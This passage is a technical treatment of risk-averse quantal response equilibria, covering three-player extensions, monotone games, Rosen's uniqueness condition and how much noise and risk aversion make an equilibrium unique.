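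Nash equilibrium is the opposite extreme, where ε and τ both go to 0, as Qu and colleagues note. Their product is then 0, so the theorem doesn't apply and doesn't conflict with PPAD-hardness. Within the permitted range, an RQE can be treated as an approximate Nash equilibrium, but the bound on its error is too weak to be useful in the case of identical players with KL penalties, log-barrier noise, A actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. The error is at most εA + τ/8, where the first term comes from noise and the second from risk aversion. If ετ ≥ 1, this sum is at least √(A/2), which is at least 1, and every profile is a 1-approximate equilibrium. Scaling up the payoffs helped in the hardness argument for quantal response equilibrium, but it doesn't help here because the players' risk aversion grows with the stakes.

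An RQE in the permitted range can still happen to be a Nash equilibrium, as with the fair coins in the original meeting game, but the theorem gives no general way to find Nash equilibria.

### Three or more players

The abstract of the conference paper promises tractable equilibria in all n-player matrix games, and its supplement gives the theorem. With several opponents, adversary i picks a joint distribution over their actions, and K_i subtracts a multiple ξ_{i,j} of each opponent j's regulariser. Adding all 2n costs leaves

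Σ_i (ε_i − Σ_{j≠i} ξ_{j,i})ν_i(π_i),

so the total is convex if ε_i ≥ Σ_{j≠i} ξ*_{j,i} for every player i. Each player's noise must offset the curvature created by everyone who fears that player. If every threshold is 1/τ, identical players need ετ ≥ n − 1.

The theorem also assumes that the penalties are jointly convex, and here the extension runs into trouble. The real opponents randomise independently, so the natural penalty compares the adversary's joint distribution p with the product of their strategies. That product is not linear in the strategies. Suppose two opponents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 0 for certain and the adversary expects (0,0), the KL divergence is 0. It is also 0 if both choose 1 and the adversary expects (1,1). Now average the two cases. The adversary expects (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/2 each, while each opponent tosses a separate coin, which puts 1/4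 on every outcome. The divergence is

½ log(½/¼) + ½ log(½/¼) = log 2.

A jointly convex function that is 0 at both ends can't equal log 2 in the middle. Convexity also fails for mixed strategies. If the opponents choose 0 with probability 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, the divergence at the midpoint is 0.22.

Mazumdar and colleagues assume joint convexity here and name no penalty that has it for three or more players. Both of their worked pairings are for two players. Their theorem on games with many stages uses the same n-player condition, so it has the same gap. Zhang and Mazumdar's 2025 paper says that the generalisation from two players "should be straightforward", but its examples of jointly convex penalties, such as KL and other divergences, are no longer jointly convex when the second argument is a product.

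Changing the distance measure does not help. Suppose a penalty is jointly convex, never negative, and zero when the adversary leaves the opponents' play unchanged. Any joint distribution p is a mixture of deterministic outcomes, and the penalty is zero at each of these outcomes when the opponents play the corresponding pure strategies. By joint convexity, the penalty is then zero for every p that matches the action probabilities in each opponent's strategy, however strongly p correlates their actions.

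Penalties like this do exist. One can compare only the marginals, with

D_i(p, π_−i) = Σ_{j≠i} KL(p^j, π_j),

where p^j is the distribution of opponent j's action under p. This is jointly convex, and with the log-barrier each threshold is 1/τ_i, so the theorem holds as stated. (Reverse KL on the marginals works in the same way with entropy.) But the players it describes are strange. Suppose a player receives 4 if two opponents both go to A and nothing otherwise, and each opponent tosses a coin. The expected payoff is 1. The adversary can imagine, at no cost, that the opponents always go to different places, which makes the gamble worthless. This happens however small τ is, so these players do not become ordinary noisy players as their risk aversion disappears.

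The fear that opponents will conspire is harmless if a player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts from each opponent, since correlation then has no effect on the average. Mazumdar and colleagues' first version of the paper, posted in August 2024, may have been written for such games. In that version and in the supplement to the conference version, the adversary's choice has one entry for each action of each opponent. In the main text of the conference version, it has one entry for each combination of actions, which general games require.

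There is a better repair for KL with the log-barrier, at the price of a stricter condition. Terms that depend only on other players' strategies don't affect play, so we can subtract ((n − 2)/τ_i)Σ_{j≠i}ν_j(π_j) from J_i. The new J_i is concave in the others' strategies if

KL(p, product of the π_j) + (n − 2)Σ_{j≠i}ν_j(π_j)

is jointly convex. To check this, let m = n − 1 be the number of opponents and write the divergence as

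Σ_a p(a) log p(a) − Σ_j Σ_b p^j(b) log π_j(b),

where a runs over joint actions and b over opponent j's actions. From the first sum, take away 1/m times the negative entropy of each marginal p^j. The remainder is an average of negative conditional entropies, which are convex. Everything else splits into separate terms, one for each opponent and action, of the form

(1/m)u log u − u log v − (m − 1) log v,

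with u = p^j(b) and v = π_j(b). The diagonal entries of the matrix of second derivatives are positive, and its determinant is (m − 1)(1 − u)/(muv²), which is never negative. So each term is convex, and so is the whole expression.

The extra terms raise the noise required to

ε_i ≥ (n − 1)Σ_{j≠i} 1/τ_j.

For identical players this is ετ ≥ (n − 1)². With two players it is the old condition ετ ≥ 1, and with three the bound is 4 instead of the 2 that the original n-player formula gives. A class of RQE is therefore learnable in every n-player game with a natural penalty, as stated in the abstract, but the class is smaller than the original formula implies.

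This repair doesn't work for reverse KL with entropy. When its first argument is a product, reverse KL contains the term −Σ_a (Π_jπ_j(a_j)) log p(a), which multiplies the opponents' strategies together. The coefficients −log p(a) have no upper bound, because p(a) can be arbitrarily small, so no finite multiple of the regularisers makes K_i concave in all the opponents' strategies at once. The supplement's definition of ξ*_{i,j} doesn't account for this because it varies only one opponent's strategy at a time.

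### Action-dependent risk aversion

Action-dependent players evaluate the risk of each action separately, so their adversary picks one distribution p_{i,a} for each action a. The supplement proves a similar theorem for them. Here K_i contains the products π_i(a)D_i(p_{i,a}, π_−i), in which the player's own strategy multiplies a penalty that depends on the opponents' strategies. Making K_i jointly concave in these strategies requires also subtracting player i's own regulariser, multiplied by a coefficient ξ_{i,i}.

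Adding the costs as before gives the condition ε_i ≥ Σ_j ξ*_{j,i}, where j now includes i. The supplement gives the sum as Σ_j ξ*_{i,j}, with the indices reversed. The two sums are equal when the players are identical, but in general a player's noise has to offset the total amount of that player's regulariser that all the adversaries subtract, not the total that the player's own adversary subtracts.

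Mazumdar and colleagues leave the explicit thresholds as an exercise. For two players with KL penalties and log-barrier noise, it is enough for adversary i to subtract 1/τ_i times player i's regulariser and 2/τ_i times the opponent's. If r and s are small changes in the probabilities of player i and the opponent, each measured relative to the size of the probability, the products in K_i contribute cross terms in rs. The inequality 2|rs| ≤ r² + s² splits each of these terms between the two regularisers. Identical players therefore need ετ ≥ 3, compared with ετ ≥ 1 under aggregate risk aversion.

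This method does not extend the result to the pairing of reverse KL with entropy, although the supplement suggests that further algebra would. The penalty contributes the term π_i(a)π_−i(b) log p_{i,a}(b), and because the logarithm has no lower bound, the threshold is infinite even with two players.

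## Monotone games and the uniqueness of equilibrium

No-regret learning can lead players to an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium is unique. Uniqueness matters for predicting play from payoffs and for training a system that should reach the same equilibrium every time. The standard condition for uniqueness is monotonicity, which concerns how the players' gradients change as their strategies change. Every socially convex game with smooth costs satisfies a weighted form of monotonicity.

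### The game map and the variational inequality

Take a convex game with smooth costs. Its game map lists each player's gradient with respect to that player's own strategy:

F(x) = (∇_1f_1(x), …, ∇_nf_n(x)).

If all players lower their own costs by gradient descent at the same speed, the whole profile moves in the direction −F(x).

At an equilibrium x*, no player can lower their own cost with a small move inside their strategy set, so ∇_if_i(x*)ᵀ(x_i − x*_i) ≥ 0 for every alternative x_i. Adding these conditions over the players gives

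F(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every profile x.

This is a variational inequality, and its solutions are exactly the equilibria. Conversely, if x* satisfies the inequality, applying it to an x that differs from x* only in player i's strategy gives player i's own condition. Since f_i is convex in x_i, that condition makes x*_i a best reply. The inequality also covers equilibria on the boundary of the strategy set, where the gradients need not be zero.

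### Three degrees of monotonicity

A game is

- monotone if (x − y)ᵀ(F(x) − F(y)) ≥ 0 for all profiles x and y;
- strictly monotone if this product is positive whenever x ≠ y;
- strongly monotone if the product is at least α‖x − y‖² for some α > 0.

With a single player, a game is monotone exactly when the player's cost is convex, meaning that its slope never falls. With several players, monotonicity still implies that each player's cost is convex in their own strategy, as Gemp and Mahadevan show by comparing profiles that differ in one player's choice. It also limits how strongly the players can affect each other's gradients.

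The usual way to check monotonicity is with the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of first derivatives of F. Integrating along the straight line from y to x gives

(x − y)ᵀ(F(x) − F(y)) = ∫₀¹ (x − y)ᵀ J(y + t(x − y)) (x − y) dt.

Only the symmetric part of J affects the integrand. A game is therefore monotone if J + Jᵀ is positive semidefinite everywhere, strictly monotone if J + Jᵀ is positive definite everywhere, and strongly monotone if every eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ is at least 2α everywhere.

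Two Cournot firms facing the price 1 − Q have gradients −1 + 2q_i + q_j. The Jacobian has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, and the game is strongly monotone with α = 1. With n firms the eigenvalues are 1 and n + 1, so α is still 1. In the meeting game the Jacobian has 0 on the diagonal and −2c elsewhere. One of its eigenvalues is −2c, so the game is not monotone.

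### Why strict monotonicity gives a unique equilibrium

Suppose a strictly monotone game had two different equilibria, x* and y*. The variational inequality at x* gives F(x*)ᵀ(y* − x*) ≥ 0, and at y* it gives F(y*)ᵀ(x* − y*) ≥ 0. Adding them gives

(x* − y*)ᵀ(F(x*) − F(y*)) ≤ 0,

which contradicts strict monotonicity. Cournot competition with linear demand and convex production costs therefore has only one equilibrium. This is true even with four or more firms, where best replies can move further and further away from it.

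Strong monotonicity also limits how far the equilibrium moves when payoffs change. If another game on the same strategy sets has game map G and equilibrium y*, a similar calculation gives

‖x* − y*‖ ≤ ‖F(y*) − G(y*)‖/α.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, use a bound of this kind to choose the best AI agents for a given prompt. They estimate from human feedback how often people prefer one agent to another, and use these estimates as payoffs in a zero-sum game with a strongly convex regulariser. The regulariser makes the equilibrium unique and limits the effect of errors in the estimates. This limit is proportional to 1/α, so a weak regulariser gives little protection against them.

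### Rosen's condition and player weights

The uniqueness theorem comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Rosen worked with payoffs and called the condition diagonal strict concavity. In terms of costs, it requires positive weights r_i for which the weighted map

(r_1∇_1f_1(x), …, r_n∇_nf_n(x))

is strictly monotone. Multiplying a player's cost by a positive number doesn't change that player's best replies, so the weighted game has the same equilibria as the original.

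The right weights can make a game monotone. Gemp and Mahadevan's example amounts to two bidders who share a communication link in proportion to their bids w_1 and w_2 and who value the whole link at 1/2 and 1. Without weights, J + Jᵀ has a negative eigenvalue at some bids, such as 0.01 and 1. If the first bidder has twice the weight of the second, the off-diagonal entries cancel and leave

J + Jᵀ = 4/(w_1 + w_2)³ × diag(w_2, w_1),

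which is positive definite whenever both bids are positive. These are the same weights that made the bidders' total cost linear.

Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, could neither prove nor refute Rosen's condition for two bidders who value the link equally. The condition holds when both bids are positive, because with equal values and equal weights J + Jᵀ is again a positive multiple of diag(w_2, w_1). If bids can be zero, the condition fails for all weights. A sole bidder gets the whole link whatever they bid, so their gradient is the same at every positive bid and the product in the definition is 0. This failure is harmless because a sole bidder would always gain by bidding less, so no such profile is an equilibrium.

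Altman and colleagues therefore weaken Rosen's condition so that they can compare the bidders' shares instead of their bids. Comparing shares gives a short proof of uniqueness for any number of bidders with increasing, concave, smooth valuations U_i. Let s_i be bidder i's share and W the total of the bids. In equilibrium, U_i′(s_i)(1 − s_i) equals W for everyone who bids and is at most W for everyone else. The left-hand side falls as s_i rises. If one equilibrium had a higher W than a second, everyone who bid in the first would have a smaller share than in the second, which is impossible because the shares sum to 1 in both. So W is unique, and it determines the shares.

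Rosen's theory also covers games in which one player's choice restricts what others can choose, and there the weights do affect the result. Suppose two people can claim shares of a cake, but their claims can't add up to more than the whole. Any division that uses the whole cake is an equilibrium, since neither person can claim more. Under Rosen's condition, each choice of weights determines one of these equilibria, called the normalised equilibrium. If each person's payoff is the logarithm of their share, person i, with weight r_i, gets r_i/(r_1 + r_2) of the cake.

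### Plain monotonicity allows a continuum of equilibria

A game that is monotone but not strictly monotone can have many equilibria, but they form a convex set. For a monotone game with a continuous map F, x* is an equilibrium exactly when F(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x. If x* is an equilibrium, monotonicity gives F(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ F(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0. Conversely, if the condition holds for every x, it holds at the point x* + t(x − x*) for small t > 0. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives F(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0 by continuity, so x* is an equilibrium. For each fixed x the condition is linear in x*, so the set of equilibria is an intersection of half-spaces and is therefore convex.

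A monotone game therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. The meeting game has exactly three, so no weights can make it monotone.

*Networks in Conflict* (Xu, Zenou and Zhou, 2019) studies players who divide their effort between several battles, such as firms in patent races or countries with disputed borders. A player's chance of winning a battle rises with their share of the total effort in it. The game map is monotone but not always strictly monotone, and for every pattern of conflicts, some cost functions produce a continuum of equilibria. But if the players' marginal costs are strongly monotone, the equilibrium is unique whatever the pattern.

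A contest with a single prize worth 1 can have a continuum of equilibria. Suppose the first player can exert up to 2 units of effort for free, while each unit costs the second player 1. If the first player exerts at least 1 unit, the second does best to exert none. The first player then wins for certain with any positive effort, so every effort between 1 and 2 by the first player, with none by the second, is an equilibrium.

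### Every smooth socially convex game is weighted monotone

Suppose a game is socially convex with weights λ_i and has smooth costs. Let H_i be the Hessian of f_i, which is the matrix of its second derivatives in the whole profile. Let J be the Jacobian of the game map with weights λ_i. Then

J + Jᵀ = Σ_i λ_iH_i + D − Σ_i λ_iG_i,

where D contains only each player's own curvature, λ_i∇²_if_i, in blocks along the diagonal, and G_i is H_i with player i's own rows and columns set to zero.

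We can check the identity block by block. In the block for two different players i and j, the first sum includes every player's cost, the last sum removes the costs of everyone except i and j, and D contributes nothing. This leaves λ_i times the cross-derivatives of f_i plus λ_j times those of f_j, as in J + Jᵀ. In player i's diagonal block, the last sum removes everyone else's cost from the first, leaving λ_i∇²_if_i, and D adds the same term again, giving 2λ_i∇²_if_i, as in J + Jᵀ.

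Social convexity makes all three terms positive semidefinite:

- Σ_i λ_iH_i, because the weighted total cost is convex;
- D, because each cost is convex in the player's own strategy;
- −Σ_i λ_iG_i, because each cost is concave in the other players' strategies.

So the weighted game is monotone. If every player's own curvature is positive definite, then so is D, which makes the game strictly monotone and its equilibrium unique by Rosen's theorem. In a quantal response game, the noise provides this curvature whether or not the players are risk-averse.

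Gemp and Mahadevan prove that socially convex games are weighted monotone and credit the argument to Peng Shi. The result is probably older. Goodman's *A Note on Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points* (1980) gave a sufficient condition for uniqueness in Rosen's games, which was probably social convexity together with strict convexity in each player's own strategy.

### Monotone games need not be socially convex

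A term in a player's cost that depends only on the other players' strategies can destroy social convexity, but it doesn't affect monotonicity, because it disappears when the cost is differentiated with respect to the player's own strategy. Any smooth game that becomes socially convex after adding such terms is therefore weighted monotone.

Monotonicity is the weaker condition even after allowing for such terms. Let two players choose x_1 and x_2 between −1 and 1, with costs

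f_i(x) = x_i²/2 + bx_1x_2.

The Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal and b elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 + b and 1 − b, and the game is monotone exactly when |b| ≤ 1. Weighting the players unequally doesn't extend this range. Social convexity requires the weighted total λx_1²/2 + (1 − λ)x_2²/2 + bx_1x_2 to be convex, which means λ(1 − λ) ≥ b². The left-hand side is at most 1/4, so the game is socially convex exactly when |b| ≤ 1/2. Adding terms to the costs doesn't extend this range either, because each cost is linear in the other player's strategy, so any added term would have to be concave and would make the total less convex.

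| b | Socially convex | Monotone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | Yes | Strongly | (0, 0) |
| −0.75 | No | Strongly | (0, 0) |
| −1 | No | Yes, but not strictly | Every (t, t) |
| −1.5 | No | No | (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |

The difference between the two conditions affects learning. Take b = −0.75, and suppose both players choose 1 in four rounds out of five and 0 in the fifth. Each player's average cost is −0.2. The best fixed choice, 0.6, would have a higher average cost of −0.18, so neither player has regret. But the average profile is (0.8, 0.8), which is not an equilibrium. So even strong monotonicity, unlike social convexity, doesn't guarantee that all no-regret play averages to an equilibrium. Guaranteeing that learning leads to an equilibrium in monotone games requires additional assumptions about the players' algorithms.

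### How much noise makes a quantal response equilibrium unique

The Jacobian test gives a simple uniqueness condition for logit QRE. Let d_1 and d_2 be small changes in two players' strategies π_1 and π_2. The game with entropy noise is strictly monotone if

ε_1 Σ_a d_1(a)²/π_1(a) + ε_2 Σ_b d_2(b)²/π_2(b) − d_1ᵀ(R_1 + R_2ᵀ)d_2

is positive whenever d_1 and d_2 are not both zero. Probabilities are at most 1, so the two sums are at least ‖d_1‖² and ‖d_2‖². The last term is at most S‖d_1‖‖d_2‖ in size, where S is the spectral norm of R_1 + R_2ᵀ, the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. If both players have noise ε, the expression is positive when

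ε > S/2.

In a zero-sum game, R_1 + R_2ᵀ = 0, so any positive amount of noise is enough. Player weights extend this to games that are zero-sum only after rescaling. If the second player always loses ten times what the first player wins, giving the first player ten times the weight makes the payoff term vanish.

For other games the condition can be much too strict. In the meeting game S = 2c, so the condition is ε > c, although ε ≥ c/2 is enough. If each player has 100 actions and the payoffs are 0 or 1 at random, S is about 100, so the condition requires noise of about 50, although any noise above 1/2 is enough.

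Measuring the changes differently gives a much better bound. Write ‖d‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of the entries of d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that Σ_a d(a)²/π(a) is at least ‖d‖₁². Let M = R_1 + R_2ᵀ, and let Δ be the largest value of

|M(a, b) − M(a, b′) − M(a′, b) + M(a′, b′)|

over all pairs of actions for each player. The entries of d_1 and d_2 each sum to zero, so the payoff term is at most (Δ/4)‖d_1‖₁‖d_2‖₁. The QRE is therefore unique if

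ε > Δ/8.

This condition is never stricter than the spectral condition, and it doesn't get worse as the number of actions grows. In the meeting game Δ = 4c, so the condition is ε > c/2, which is the true threshold except for the boundary case. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Δ is at most 4, which gives the threshold of 1/2.

### More than two players

Melo (2022), in *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria*, uses variational inequalities for several kinds of noise. These include nested logit, in which similar actions, such as two roads to the same place, share part of their payoff shock. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, draw on Melo's work for a condition that covers logit noise in any finite game with n players. They define the influence bound δ as the most that one opponent can change the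 payoff of any of a player's actions by switching action. The QRE is unique if every player has noise above

δ(n − 1).

This condition is easy to check, but it doesn't account for whether the players' interests conflict. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, δ = 2, so the condition requires ε > 2, even though any positive noise is enough for uniqueness.

Applying the Δ argument to each pair of players halves the noise required for uniqueness to δ(n − 1)/2. This bound can't be improved in general. Suppose n people choose between two meeting places and each gets c for every other person who comes to the same place. Then δ = c, and the earlier calculation for two players, with c replaced by c(n − 1), shows there are several QRE whenever ε < c(n − 1)/2. So in some games the noise needed for uniqueness grows with the number of players.

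The noise level that guarantees uniqueness need not grow with the number of players if each player interacts with only a few others. In a network game, each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with their neighbours. Let S be the largest spectral norm of R_1 + R_2ᵀ across these games. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, proved that the QRE is unique if every player's noise exceeds S/2 times the largest number of neighbours any player has. In a ring, everyone has two neighbours, so the bound stays at S however many players join.

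A star network is harder to handle because the central player has n − 1 neighbours while every other player has one. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace the largest number of neighbours with ρ, the spectral norm of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. In a star with 101 players, the largest number of neighbours is 100 but ρ is 10, so the required noise falls by a factor of ten.

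Hussain and colleagues prove this version only for networks in which every pair of neighbours plays the same two-player game, but the restriction is unnecessary. Let v_i be the size of the change in player i's strategy. The payoff terms in the Jacobian test are at most S/2 times the sum of v_iv_j over all ordered pairs of neighbours, and that sum is at most ρΣ_iv_i². So noise above Sρ/2 is enough even if different pairs play different games.

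Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extend the analysis to random networks, where the noise needed depends on the expected number of neighbours. Their basic condition is ε > Sρ, twice what the 2024 paper requires. In their simulations of sparse networks, 200 players with little noise still settled at an equilibrium. They contrast this with a 2018 study by Sanders and co-authors, where every player interacted with every other and learning failed to settle with as few as five players.

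Adding noise to make an equilibrium unique can make the players worse off. In the two-player meeting game with c = 4 and ε = 1, the players can settle at an equilibrium where they meet about 96% of the time. Raising ε to 2 leaves only the equilibrium where both toss coins and meet half the time. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras also find games in which payoffs fall as noise pushes the players towards equilibrium. The 2024 paper therefore starts with enough noise for uniqueness, then gradually reduces the noise of whichever player is furthest from a best response, and stops when learning no longer settles.

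## How much noise and risk aversion uniqueness requires

The learning theorem shows how players can find a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), but not whether it is the only one. Mazumdar and colleagues remark that uniqueness would follow from the link between socially convex and monotone games, for which they cite Gemp and Mahadevan, but they don't carry out the argument. The argument is short, and monotonicity requires much less noise and risk aversion than the learning theorem does.

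### Uniqueness under the learning condition

When ε_1ε_2 ≥ ξ*_1ξ*_2, the two-player game with costs f_1 and f_2 is socially convex. If the costs are also smooth, the game is weighted monotone, and by Rosen's theorem its equilibrium is unique when the noise terms are strictly convex. However, f_i may have kinks because it is a maximum over the imagined adversary's choices. Uniqueness can still be proved directly, without using derivatives.

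Suppose π and π′ are different equilibria with midpoint m, and suppose player 1's strategies differ between them. Player 1's cost is strictly convex in their own strategy, so each best reply is unique. Playing m_1 instead is therefore strictly worse against both π_2 and π′_2. Since f_1 is concave in the opponent's strategy,

f_1(m) ≥ ½[f_1(m_1, π_2) + f_1(m_1, π′_2)] > ½[f_1(π) + f_1(π′)].

The same inequality holds for player 2, with ≥ in place of >. The weighted total cost at the midpoint is therefore higher than the average of its values at the two ends, which contradicts the convexity of the total.

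Uniqueness also strengthens the learning result. In a general socially convex game, the players' average strategies approach the set of equilibria but may keep moving within it. Here the equilibrium is unique, so the average strategies converge to it.

### Why the payoffs drop out

Zhang and Mazumdar approached uniqueness in 2025 through the four-player game, in which each adversary is a player. Its game map lists the four gradients:

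- for player i: −R_ip_i + ε_i∇ν_i(π_i);
- for adversary i: R_iᵀπ_i + (1/τ_i)∇_pD_i(p_i, π_−i).

Monotonicity depends only on the symmetric part of the Jacobian. The payoff matrix R_i cancels there because it enters player i's gradient with a minus sign and adversary i's with a plus sign. The remaining matrix splits into two blocks, each pairing a player with the other player's adversary. For example, player 1 is paired with adversary 2, who chooses an imagined version of player 1's strategy.

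Let N be the second derivative of ν_1. Let P and Q be the second derivatives of D_2 in p_2 and in π_1, and let C contain the cross-derivatives. The four-player game is strongly monotone with constant α exactly when the matrix

[ ε_1N, Cᵀ/(2τ_2) ; C/(2τ_2), P/τ_2 ] − αI

and its counterpart for player 2 are positive semidefinite everywhere. Neither matrix contains a payoff. If the four-player game is strictly monotone, it has one equilibrium, and since different RQE would produce different equilibria of that game, the RQE is unique too.

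### A threshold sixteen times lower

The matrix condition has a simple consequence if each penalty is smooth and jointly convex. Player 1 and adversary 1 get the weight λ_1, and player 2 and adversary 2 get λ_2. Each player needs the same weight as their own adversary, because otherwise the payoffs would not cancel.

Let d be a change in player 1's strategy and w a change in adversary 2's choice. Their contribution to the monotonicity test is

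λ_1ε_1 dᵀNd + (λ_2/τ_2)(wᵀPw + wᵀCd).

Joint convexity of D_2, applied to the combined change (w, d/2), gives

wᵀPw + wᵀCd + ¼dᵀQd ≥ 0.

The bracket is therefore at least −¼dᵀQd. By the definition of the curvature threshold, (1/τ_2)dᵀQd is at most ξ*_2 dᵀNd. So the contribution is at least

(λ_1ε_1 − λ_2ξ*_2/4) dᵀNd.

(Taking a Schur complement, which minimises over w exactly, gives the same bound.) This is positive for every non-zero d if 4λ_1ε_1 > λ_2ξ*_2. The other block requires 4λ_2ε_2 > λ_1ξ*_1. Suitable weights exist exactly when

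ε_1ε_2 > ξ*_1ξ*_2/16.

Under this condition, the test is positive whenever either player's strategy changes, so the equilibrium strategies are unique. The learning theorem requires ε_1ε_2 to be at least ξ*_1ξ*_2.

The factor of 16 arises because adversary 2's gradient depends on player 1's strategy, but player 1's gradient doesn't depend on adversary 2. The dependence comes from the penalty, which keeps the imagined strategy close to the real one. Because it runs only one way, taking the symmetric part halves the cross-derivatives. The bound depends on their square, so the noise needed falls by a factor of four for each player. Social convexity allows no such reduction, because it has to cancel the penalty's full curvature in the opponent's strategy.

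When KL is paired with the log-barrier, or reverse KL with negative entropy, ξ* = 1/τ and this is the bound of 1/16 on ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 that Zhang and Mazumdar published in 2026.

Their 2025 paper used equal weights, for which the argument above requires both 4ε_1 > ξ*_2 and 4ε_2 > ξ*_1. If ε_1 = 0.1 and the other three parameters are 1, the first inequality fails, but the weighted condition holds because the product of all four parameters, 0.1, is above 1/16. The 2025 paper's explicit sufficient condition leaves half of P unused, so it requires twice as much noise as the equal-weight bound.

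### Two actions and three equilibria

Take two players with two actions each, the entropic risk measure (whose penalty is KL), log-barrier noise, and the same ε and τ. Suppose player 1 chooses the first action with probability x, and adversary 2 imagines that this probability is p. If x changes by t and p by s, their contribution to the monotonicity test with equal weights is

εt²[1/x² + 1/(1−x)²] + (1/τ)[s²/(p(1−p)) − st/(x(1−x))].

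This quadratic is positive for all non-zero changes exactly when

4ετ[x² + (1−x)²] > p(1−p).

The left-hand side is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 2ετ, and the right-hand side is at most 1/4. So the four-player game is strictly monotone, whatever the payoffs, if

ετ > 1/8.

Below 1/8 uniqueness fails in the meeting game with stakes c = 1/τ. Both players tossing a fair coin is always an equilibrium of this game. To see whether there are others, suppose the partner leans slightly towards A, so that twice the probability of A minus 1 is a small number m. The player's best reply then has a lean of

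cm/(4ε + τc²/2).

Both noise and risk aversion reduce the response. With c = 1/τ, the response is m/(4ετ + 1/2), which is larger than m when ετ < 1/8. In that case, players who respond to each other move away from fair coins. Their best replies are continuous and never give any action probability 1, so there is another equilibrium on each side of the fair-coin one.

With ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, the stakes are c = 1, and every equilibrium is symmetric because each player's best reply rises with the partner's probability of A. Writing m = 2x − 1, the condition for an equilibrium is

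tanh(artanh(m) − m/2) = 0.4m/(1 − m²).

Its solutions are m = 0 and m ≈ ±0.598. Both players go to A with probability 0.5, about 0.80 or about 0.20.

With the same noise, slightly more risk aversion (τ above 1.25) would give these players a unique equilibrium in every game, whereas the learning theorem requires τ ≥ 10. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, the meeting game has several equilibria when the stakes c are between roughly 0.55 and 1.45. Noise removes the extra equilibria at lower stakes, and risk aversion removes them at higher stakes.

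### Exact thresholds

The threshold of 1/8 is half the value of 1/4 that Zhang and Mazumdar's condition gives for identical players, and it isn't special to two actions. For KL with the log-barrier, let r_j be the change in the probability of player 1's action j divided by that probability. The adversary's changes must sum to zero. Minimising over them turns the contribution of player 1 and adversary 2 into

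λ_1ε_1 Σ_j r_j² − (λ_2/(4τ_2)) Var(r),

where the variance is taken under the imagined distribution p_2. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), so Var(r) is at most ½Σ_j r_j². Any number of actions therefore gives the condition

ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 > 1/64.

No weaker condition on the product ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 guarantees uniqueness. Suppose player i has stakes c_i = √(8ε_i/τ_i) in the meeting game. Player i then responds to a small lean by the other player with a lean 1/√(8ε_iτ_i) times as large. When ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 is below 1/64, the product of the two players' multipliers exceeds 1, and the game has several equilibria.

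The same calculation shows that the general bound, ξ*_1ξ*_2/16, is already exact for three other pairings. The table gives the thresholds for identical players.

| Penalty | Regulariser | ετ needed by the learning theorem | ετ above which every two-player game has one RQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Log-barrier | 1 | 1/8 |
| Reverse KL | Negative entropy | 1 | 1/4 |
| Reverse KL | Log-barrier | 1/2 | 1/8 |
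| ½‖p − π‖² | Negative entropy | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| KL | Negative entropy | No guarantee | No such level |

Between the two thresholds, every game has a unique equilibrium, but this doesn't guarantee that every kind of no-regret play averages to it. In monotone games generally, no-regret play can have a different average.

### Entropic risk with logit noise

The last row of the table pairs entropic risk with logit noise, which the learning theorem doesn't cover. Uniqueness itself fails for this pairing, however noisy and risk-averse the players are, so the gap is not just a weakness of the proof.

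Suppose two players each get 20 if they meet, whether at A or at B. A player who goes to A alone gets 10, and one who goes to B alone gets 0. Let ε = τ = 1, which would satisfy the learning condition for the first two pairings in the table. With entropic risk and logit noise, this game has three symmetric equilibria. In one, each player goes to A with probability about 0.72. In the other two, each player goes to B with probability less than 1 in 40,000.

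The near-certain equilibria exist because logit noise makes the probability of a costly mistake exponentially small in the stakes. The KL adversary can multiply that probability by at most a factor exponential in the stakes, so the mistake can remain negligible even after this increase. Under the log-barrier, mistakes are common enough that this factor outweighs their rarity.

Higher values of ε and τ don't restore the guarantee of a unique equilibrium. Suppose each player gets k(ετ + 1) for meeting at either place, kετ for going to A alone and 0 for going to B alone. When k is large enough, the players have one equilibrium near the maximin strategy and another in which they almost always go to A.

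This example also shows that even a better proof could not use social convexity to establish the learning theorem for this pairing. A socially convex game with strictly convex noise terms has only one equilibrium. Because this game has more than one, no choice of weights makes it socially convex. Players with entropic risk and logit noise may still learn to play an equilibrium, but which one they reach can depend on where they start.

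*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* nevertheless describes RQE as "unique by construction" and applies its stability result to this pairing. The result relies on the strong curvature of each player's cost in their own strategy. This curvature gives each player a unique best reply to any opponent's strategy, but there can still be several profiles of mutual best replies.

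### How far the equilibrium moves when payoffs change

When the equilibrium is unique, it is a function of the payoffs, and one can ask how sensitive that function is. Zhang and Mazumdar's 2025 paper proves that if the four-player game is strongly monotone with constant α, and the payoffs change from R to R′, the equilibrium strategies move by at most

2(√A_1 + √A_2)‖R − R′‖∞/α.

Here A_i is player i's number of actions and ‖R − R′‖∞ is the largest change in any single payoff.

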